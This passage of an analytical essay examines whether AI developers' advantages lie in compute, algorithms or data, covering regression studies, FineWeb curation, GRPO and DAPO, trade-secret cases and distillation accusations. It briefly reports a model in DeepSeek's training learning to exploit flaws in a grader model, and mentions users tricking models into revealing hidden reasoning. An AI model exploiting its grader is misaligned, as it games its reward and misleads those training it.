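ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i.

The term δ is progress that all developers share, ν is the developer's own advantage, or "secret sauce", and ε is whatever remains. Since β is 0.79, a term of size x has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). For the last period δ is 0.69, which gives the reported 7.5-fold shared progress.

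The claim that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier rests on very few models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the equation's measure of performance rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, but GPT-4.5's model-specific remainder was 1.3 lower than Llama 2's. Compute therefore explains more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 performed oddly poorly for the compute it used.

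OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute. The figure of 10^27.6 FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size and training text of closed models, and Mertens and colleagues say such estimates are very uncertain. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. An overestimate would produce this pattern, in which compute gets too much credit and GPT-4.5 looks inexplicably wasteful. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the growth in compute since Llama 2 would be about 600-fold instead of 5,000-fold. At the same β, compute would still explain 2.2 of the 2.5, so the conclusion would still hold for this pair of models.

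Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, and compute is still the largest contributor. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6ND for its 14.8 trillion tokens only if N includes all 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 4 times as much as Llama 2's instead of 70 times. At the same β, compute would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement. This calculation is rough, since correcting every such model would also change β, but it makes the 80 to 90 percent estimate look much less robust than the paper suggests.

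The uncounted compute of teacher models, the larger models that a small one learns from, helps explain some of the most striking estimates of secret sauce. Microsoft is estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but it trained its Phi models largely on text written by larger models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to pass a fixed threshold of 15 percent, seems to need a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan UL2, the first to pass it. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original.

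The regression's estimates are very imprecise for the companies whose secrets people worry about most. OpenAI's estimated compute efficiency is about ten times that of small developers, but a rough 95 percent interval runs from a fifth to 550 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. The data also end in March 2025. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

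Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied 92 open models whose developers had published the number of parameters and training tokens, so they didn't have to guess at compute. They first predicted results on 12 benchmarks from those two numbers alone. Adding details of the architecture and the mixture of text made the predictions 3 to 28 percent better, depending on the benchmark. The sample contains only ordinary Transformers, without mixtures of experts or post-training. Their algorithms are too similar to explain much of the difference between models, so the result is weak evidence that scale matters more than the algorithm.

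### What would settle the matter

The evidence is uneven, and the studies differ in what they leave out:

| Study | What it varies | What it leaves out | Which view it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Nothing directly; compares models over time | Differences between developers, post-training, any split between data and algorithm | That compute matters most |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Components of the algorithm, and compute up to small scale | Experiments on data, large runs, unpublished methods | That the most valuable algorithms are public and need compute |
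| Patel and Han | Method and dataset | Large runs, post-training, private data | That data matter more than the algorithm |
| Mertens and colleagues | Nothing directly; compares models by developer | Reasoning models, the compute of teacher models | That compute matters most at the frontier, and that companies have real advantages in small models |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing directly; compares open models by design | Closed models, unusual architectures, post-training | That scale matters more than published design choices |

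No study has tested whether know-how is scarce by giving different teams the same method and data. The best hints are indirect. Mertens and colleagues find large differences in efficiency between models from the same company, and Gundlach and colleagues got very different results from an LSTM by changing one setting.

A leading developer could settle much of this by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with its private method and data. At each of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would train four models, one for each combination of method (its own or the best public one) and data (its own or the best public data). It would tune all the models equally well and give them the same post-training. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $3 an hour, the twelve pretraining runs would cost about $9 million before tuning. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on experiments,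 so the obstacle is mainly that the results would be secret too.

If the private method were several times as efficient as the public one on the same data, Amodei's claim about a few lines of code would look right. If its lead grew with the training budget, that would mean the secret depended on scale. Testing for know-how would also require the developer to give its method and data to a capable team elsewhere and see how much worse that team's model turned out.

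## Data curation and reinforcement learning, where data and algorithm are hard to separate

Patel and Han attributed a larger saving to better data than to better methods, but the better data depended heavily on programs that select web pages. The experiment supports the view that the secrets lie in data if such programs count as data, and the opposite view if they count as algorithms. Data and algorithm are even harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model generates most of the text it learns from.

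### From a web crawl to a training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write in *The FineWeb Datasets* that companies often treat their methods of choosing text as "closely guarded trade secrets". They published their own dataset, the code that made it and the experiments behind each decision. They started from 96 snapshots of the web made by Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download. To test each step, they trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on text processed with and without that step.

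The first step is to extract the text from the web pages. Common Crawl supplies text files, but they include a lot of menus and boilerplate. Running an open-source extraction program on the original pages took more computation but led to a better model. The team then removed adult sites, pages that probably weren't in English and pages with obvious faults such as heavy repetition.

Much of the remaining text was duplicated, since the same article can appear on many sites and in many snapshots. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns every run into a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is s, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different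 runs in the two together. FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The program therefore catches about 5 percent of pairs with s = 0.5, 77 percent with s = 0.75 and nearly all with s = 0.9.

The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working back from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model. To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth that the procedure had kept and another on pages it had removed. The removed pages produced the better model. The kept pages had more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and so reappear in later snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and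 worked much better.

A competitor could learn this lesson from one sentence, though it may not hold everywhere. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) acknowledges the problem but still removes duplicates globally, on the grounds that a much larger collection can tolerate losing some good pages. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies across twelve years of crawls, reducing 185 billion documents to 41 billion.

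Penedo and colleagues then used the badly deduplicated 2013 text as a sample of poor writing and the better version as a sample of good writing, and compared the two on more than 50 statistics. This led to three new rules, which drop a page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 percent.

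A classifier made a much bigger difference. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. The team trained a small classifier to predict these grades, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages with a predicted grade of at least 3. They called the result FineWeb-Edu.

| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
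| Extraction and basic filters | 36 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Rules about punctuation, repetition and line length | 15 trillion |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.3 trillion |

With the same amount of training, the classifier raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a test of school science. On MMLU, a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu matched one of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens of the next-best public dataset, which is about an eightfold gain in compute efficiency on that test. The classifier also favors pages about education and history over pages about business and entertainment, so the quality it measures is partly usefulness for exams.

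Finding the pipeline required training more than 70 models and took an estimated 80,000 H100 hours, or about $240,000 at $3 an hour. Others can now skip this work. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes a model whose makers relied on the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and three other public collections, and added only three simple filters of their own.

They still had to decide how much of each source to use. Their mixture of about 450 billion tokens is roughly 80 percent web text, and the rest includes code and scientific papers. Finding good proportions usually means training models on different mixtures and comparing them. *Decouple Searching from Training* proposes merging trained models to reduce the compute this search needs. *DataOrchestra* (2026) tailors the processing to each document instead of using the same pipeline for all of them. It also cites recent work that questions whether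 filtering is necessary.

### Rewriting the web

Many developers now also use language models to rewrite web pages before training on them. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested which rewriting instructions work best. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests.

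| Training text | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| High-quality FineWeb pages | 11.8 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten as textbook-like passages | 11.8 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| DCLM, the best web dataset without rewriting | 13.8 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

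All four rewritten versions used the same source pages and the same rewriting model, so the spread in their scores, from 11.8 to 15.3, comes from a few sentences of instructions. A larger rewriting model didn't help, since one with 27 billion parameters led to a score of 14.8, compared with 15.3 for one with a billion. However, the tests include arithmetic problems and questions about tables, so the best formats may have scored well partly because they resemble the tests.

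Niklaus and colleagues published their instructions, their code and 486 billion tokens of rewritten text. A company that had found the best instruction first could have kept it secret. Though written in English rather than code, the instruction would have fitted Amodei's description of a valuable secret a few lines long.

### Millidge's case for data progress

Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and Epoch AI considers his the best argument for that view. He draws on experience in the field and doesn't claim to have measured the effect. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 is far better than Meta's Llama 2, even though the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's training text, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test models on. He also cites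 the synthetic text behind Microsoft's Phi models and the large sums developers pay data-labeling companies. He can think of few changes to the algorithm in the same period that had a comparable effect.

The comparison with Llama 2 is suggestive, but Qwen3 was also trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge proposed a cleaner test: training old and new architectures on old and new datasets. Patel and Han ran an experiment close to this at small scale, and the results supported his view.

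The best objection to Millidge's view is that progress looks fast even without the data he emphasizes. Epoch AI notes that some estimates try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text, yet still find very fast progress. If better data explained nearly all the progress, leaving out the models that benefited most should have slowed the measured rate considerably. A defender of Millidge can answer that a filter like FineWeb-Edu's improves a model without any synthetic text, so these exclusions miss much of the progress in data. Models also kept improving in the year before Epoch AI's essay, although training compute hardly grew. Better data explain this more easily than the rival explanation that a few changes to the algorithm became more valuable as compute grew.

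Millidge is probably right about the models people compare most, but his conclusion depends on what he counts as "better data". He includes both more suitable raw material and better methods of selecting and producing text, and these methods are programs and instructions.

### What to call a secret filter

The gain from FineWeb-Edu can support different answers to the question of where secrets lie:

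| What counts as data | Where the eightfold gain belongs | Where the secrets would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that determines the training text | Data | Mostly in data |
| Only raw material, such as pages and books | Algorithm | Mostly in methods, since the raw pages are public |
| Only what is too bulky to explain in a conversation | Algorithm | In short secrets, whatever people call them |

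The narrow definition of the algorithm leads to the answer in the top row. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which includes filters but not datasets, leads to the answer in the middle row. Under RAND's definition, most of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han credited to data would count as algorithmic progress. Rewritten text is hard to classify under any definition, because turning one dataset into another this way takes a short instruction and a lot of chip time.

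Size is probably the most useful criterion for someone who wants to protect secrets. FineWeb-Edu takes up terabytes, but its rules, its grading instructions and the threshold of 3 would fit on a few pages. A competitor who had those pages could rebuild something close to the dataset from the same public crawl. Running the classifier over all of FineWeb took only 6,000 H100 hours. But nobody can rebuild a company's user conversations or licensed books from a description. So a secret that is "in the data" may be very hard to copy, or it may be short enough for a departing employee to remember.

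### The update behind R1

Millidge makes an exception for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which he counts as a major algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on its datasets. This kind of training has become central to the leading models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If this is right, 18 months of improvement at OpenAI came from post-training alone.

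The best-known public method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checker gives each one a reward r. The advantage of answer i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, the number DeepSeek used for R1, and gets four right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from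 the question.

The program then adjusts the parameters to increase the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. If the advantage is positive, increasing ρᵢ improves the objective, but only up to 1 + ε. This clipping prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, the weight on D, is small (0.001 for R1).

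The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory for one full set of weights, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The saving matters more than any gain in quality. In a comparison on mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at its common default of 0.95, but nearly caught up once the engineers changed it to 1.

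### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model, with rewards only for correct final answers and the right format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team therefore added a few thousand readable examples, a further round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

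All this took 147,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. That is about 5 percent of the cost it reported for pretraining the underlying model. The figure excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model.

The GRPO formula was public from the start, but outsiders who used it couldn't match DeepSeek's results. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University complained in *DAPO* (2025) that DeepSeek's paper seemed to omit critical details. A revised version of DeepSeek's paper gives many of them, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and a clipping limit ε of 10, where most programs use 0.2. According to the revision, setting this limit too low makes the model worse, and setting it too high can make training unstable.

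The paper still describes the training questions mainly by type and number, with a few examples. It lists 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which the paper gives as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number of reasoning questions listed. R1-Zero may have used a different set from R1, but a team trying to repeat the work would need to know whether it did.

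### Rebuilding the recipe in the open

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and scored 30 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same model. Five changes closed the gap:

| Change, in the order the team added them | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
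| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of its answer | 42 |
| Skip questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 |

The final system needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. The team released its code and a set of 17,000 questions, whose answers it had converted to whole numbers to make them easy to check.

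The new clipping limit shows how small such a detail can be. With ε at 0.2, the model has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one round of updates, so it rarely learns to try something unusual. A limit of 0.28 allows 0.0128. DeepSeek already knew to loosen the limit, and its own value of 10 would allow 0.11.

The table supports the view that short secrets can be valuable, since each change needs only a few lines of code. It is less reliable as a measure of how much each change helps, because the gains could depend on the order of the changes and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

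Dhillon, Brandfonbrener and Agarwal (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing such choices, over a million dollars' worth at $3 an hour. They describe progress in reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^B),

where R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ the share at the start, A the ceiling, C the compute used, K the compute needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B the steepness of the curve. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

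A secret that raises the ceiling matters more than one that only makes training faster, because a competitor can't make up for it by buying more compute. In pretraining, a company with a worse algorithm can catch up by using more compute, because the loss keeps falling. But if one company's reinforcement learning recipe has a ceiling of 60 percent and its competitor's has a ceiling of 50 percent, the competitor can't reach 55 percent with that recipe, however many chips it has. It would need a better pretrained model, different questions or the other company's method.

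*JustRL* (2025) is evidence that many of the tricks are unnecessary. It trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models in a single stage, using the same fixed settings for both. The models averaged 54.9 and 64.3 percent on nine mathematics benchmarks and used half as much compute as more elaborate methods. Training remained stable for more than 4,000 steps. But one of the starting models had already learned from R1's answers, and small models are easier to train stably.

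### Questions, graders and their cost

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute. Its list of contributions is consistent with this, crediting one researcher with proposing the GRPO algorithm and two with refining it, while separate groups worked on data and rewards for programming, mathematics and other subjects.

Good graders are hard to make. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its questions because it couldn't check them reliably. For programming problems, it had a model write programs that generate test cases, then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and selected those that caught incorrect solutions. When DeepSeek used another model to grade helpfulness, the grades kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the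 grader. DeepSeek therefore used such grades only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

For work beyond mathematics and short programs, developers need RL environments, in which a model can take actions and a program or a person scores the result. Programs can build some of these environments. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline, SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 code changes from the software site GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before it and passes afterwards, and if it breaks nothing else. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5 percent. The filter resembles FineWeb's. DeepSeek used a similar number of GitHub tasks to train its V3.2 model.

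Other environments take much more human work. Contractors copy websites such as DoorDash so that models can practice using them. Doctors, lawyers and accountants invent tasks, write model answers and draw up grading rubrics. Most of the spending figures come from commentators:

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All post-training of R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek's own figure, for chip time only |
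| One copied website | About $20,000 | Commentators, Kourabi and Patel |
| Scale AI's revenue in 2024 | Over $1.4 billion | Commentators, Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge AI's annual revenue | About $1 billion | Commentators' estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic | Billions of dollars | Commentators, Epoch AI |

Scale AI and Surge AI supply human-made training data, and much of their revenue comes from AI developers. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites. Three hundred copies would cost about $6 million, so expert labor probably accounts for much more of the spending than the copies do. A developer can reuse an environment for later models, and many suppliers sell under exclusive contracts. In pretraining, by contrast, all developers could start from much the same web.

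### Whether the algorithm is still simple

The reinforcement-learning algorithm is as short and public as the pretraining algorithm. GRPO's central formula fits on one line, and anyone can download DAPO's code. The claim that the algorithm is simple is therefore true in the literal sense.

The conclusion that the secrets must lie in data and compute is weaker for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A few small changes raised the same model's AIME score from 30 to 50, and if some recipes level off at lower performance, more compute can't make up the difference. The conclusion is stronger if questions and graders count as data, since developers pay so much for them. But a grader is often a program, and it shapes the training as directly as the loss does in pretraining.

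Data of this kind may also be easy to steal because it is small. R1's 26,000 mathematics questions average 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens in total, and would fit in an email attachment of roughly 12 megabytes. DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on nearly 5 million times as much text.

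## How quickly each input reaches competitors

How quickly each input spreads matters as much as what it adds to a model, because a secret gives its owner a lead only until others have it or something that works as well. A set of training questions that fits in an email can reach a competitor in seconds, but a competitor may wait years for another 100,000 chips.

### How long new methods stay exclusive

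Reasoning models are the best-documented case. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and several other developers also had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, but Ho calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". He assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little, so the figure is mainly a guess about GPT-4o's pretraining. Most of R1's total is also pretraining. The tenfold difference is therefore very weak evidence about which company was better at the new method.

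OpenAI presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true gap between the two companies was probably longer than four months. Anthropic may have been much quicker than DeepSeek. Ho has heard that it reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, which is hearsay, but he finds it believable. If it's true, the most useful thing a strong competitor learned from o1 was that this kind of training works. Ho compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did.

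DeepSeek also had a head start, because its pretrained model, V3, was ready by December 2024 and R1 needed only post-training. A company that has to pretrain a new model first might need three months for the training run, even if it knew every detail of a competitor's model on the day of release, and the competitor would keep improving in the meantime.

Outsiders also came close to copying AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, before they had its details. DeepMind showed in late 2020 that the program worked, and outsiders knew its general design, including its use of attention to compare related protein sequences. About seven months later, a small academic team published a program called RoseTTAFold, which it had built without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, loss function or training tricks. DeepMind published those details the same day. On proteins from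 the field's main contest, Epoch AI reads RoseTTAFold's score off a chart as 80 percent, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. A rough description was enough to recover most of the performance, and the unpublished details may account for the rest.

The essay's estimate that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 is less reliable. It implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second for each of the team's V100 chips, whose matrix units can do about 125 trillion. If the team used those units equally well, RoseTTAFold used more compute than AlphaFold 2.

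Performance that depends on a very large training run has spread more slowly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, the largest Llama 3, matched GPT-4 on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The architecture was an ordinary Transformer, so Meta had less to work out than DeepSeek did with R1, but Meta took much longer. The time needed to build a big enough cluster is a likely reason, though Meta may also have started late.

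Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but many more go from universities to the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably brings the leading companies more knowledge than it takes from them. But a company still has its methods after a researcher takes them to a competitor, so even a few moves from leading companies to smaller ones can spread a great deal of knowledge.

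Methods also spread between Chinese and American companies through publication. DeepSeek has published GRPO and a form of attention that needs less memory, and American companies can use both. After R1, several other Chinese companies began to publish their weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba, however, keeps its best models closed, and Meta has switched between open and closed models. Methods may spread more slowly if the companies that now publish stop.

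### What the trade-secret cases are about

The best-known criminal case concerns hardware and the software that runs it, the kind of secrets that the third view emphasizes. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's TPU chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China, Zhisuan. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it", one of the company's documents said of Google's platform of ten thousand chips, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

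A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. In September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing.

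Elon Musk's xAI has sued over something closer to Amodei's few lines of code. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok models, alleging that he had copied confidential documents before leaving for OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) quotes xAI's claim in the complaint that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of effort. xAI made this estimate as the plaintiff, and no court has tested it in the company's later case against OpenAI.

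That case, filed in September 2025, at first covered a wide range of confidential information, including source code. It eventually narrowed to the allegation that Li had disclosed xAI's reinforcement-learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June 2026 and refused to let xAI try again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have.

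She also held that a company doesn't "acquire" a trade secret in the legal sense merely by hearing it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* concludes that a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets risks a lawsuit, but that this alone doesn't make the new employer liable. If other courts agree, the law will give companies little protection against competitors who learn a short secret in conversation. The ruling doesn't settle whether Li disclosed anything or what the information was worth.

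The newest disputes are about consumer devices, not training. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over confidential files that a former Apple engineer allegedly downloaded. OpenAI denies the allegations. In November it filed counterclaims accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's device plans through a rehired employee, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Sues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft in California*.

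| Case | What someone took or allegedly took | Kind of secret | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Ding | Documents on chips, networking and cluster software | Hardware and know-how | Theft convictions, under appeal |
| xAI v. Li | Confidential documents about xAI's technology | Not specified in detail | Filed August 2025 |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Post-training techniques for Grok 4 | Algorithm and recipe | Dismissed June 2026 |
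| Apple v. OpenAI, with counterclaims | Files and plans for devices | Consumer products | Both sides' claims filed in 2026 |

None of these cases centers on a training dataset. But lawsuits are a poor sample of what leaks, because someone has to notice the leak and be able to prove it. Ding's uploads left a record, but explaining a method over lunch doesn't. The number of suits is also a poor measure of how much leaks, because suits could become more common for other reasons. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports lawyers' view that companies turn to trade-secret law because competition for engineers is fierce and AI has little other legal protection.

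Stolen files are also of limited use without the owner's experience and machines. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that running a stolen model wouldn't be very difficult, but using it to develop the next one would be much harder because its makers had optimized it for a different cluster.

### Getting the benefit of data without the data

Large datasets are too big to leak through conversation the way methods can. The small, expensive datasets used in reinforcement learning are more exposed. The doctors and programmers who write questions for AI developers know what they wrote, and they work for suppliers whose computers the developers don't secure. A break-in at one supplier could expose questions and grading rubrics from several developers.

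A competitor can also get part of the benefit of a dataset through distillation, by training on the outputs of a model that learned from it. Originally, distillation meant training a smaller model, the student, on the probabilities that its teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" 7 percent. A student trained on the probabilities learns both numbers, but one trained only on the text learns just that the next word was "Canberra". Outsiders who use a closed model mostly get only the text, so they need more examples to learn the same thing.

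DeepSeek showed how much text alone can do. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. At around 5,000 tokens each, this is only about 4 billion tokens. (Epoch AI's essay says that the students also had access to R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the examples.) The essay compares their scores on AIME, on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

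| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student does nearly as well as R1, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest scores 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH but little more than a third as high on AIME, and on GPQA it is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. How much of a teacher's ability a student gains depends on the student's size and on the test.

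The reduction in compute also depends on the test. Distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts results that differ this much, so it looks for cases where the distilled model kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its recipe combined distillation with other techniques, so the essay treats sixfold as an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, and the speed of OpenAI's small models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters. The essay tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce compute several-fold.

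That may be generous for an outsider. OpenAI had full access to its large models' probabilities when it made its small models from them, yet the small models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Student models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on anything else. And a student that has copied a teacher's reasoning still needs its own reinforcement learning to handle a wide range of tasks, so its maker still has to build and run environments.

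The teacher model's owner can also make copying harder by selling its best model only to selected customers, or by hiding the reasoning that leads to an answer. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some companies hide the reasoning because this makes distillation much harder, though users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

### The accusations of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method that companies apply to their own models, but it objects to who distilled Claude and how they got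 access.

The three companies' shares are very unequal. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the total down, and one can turn the exchanges into tokens with the figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange that the commentator Nathan Lambert suggests:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main target | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools | 130 billion |
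| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning | 1.5 billion |

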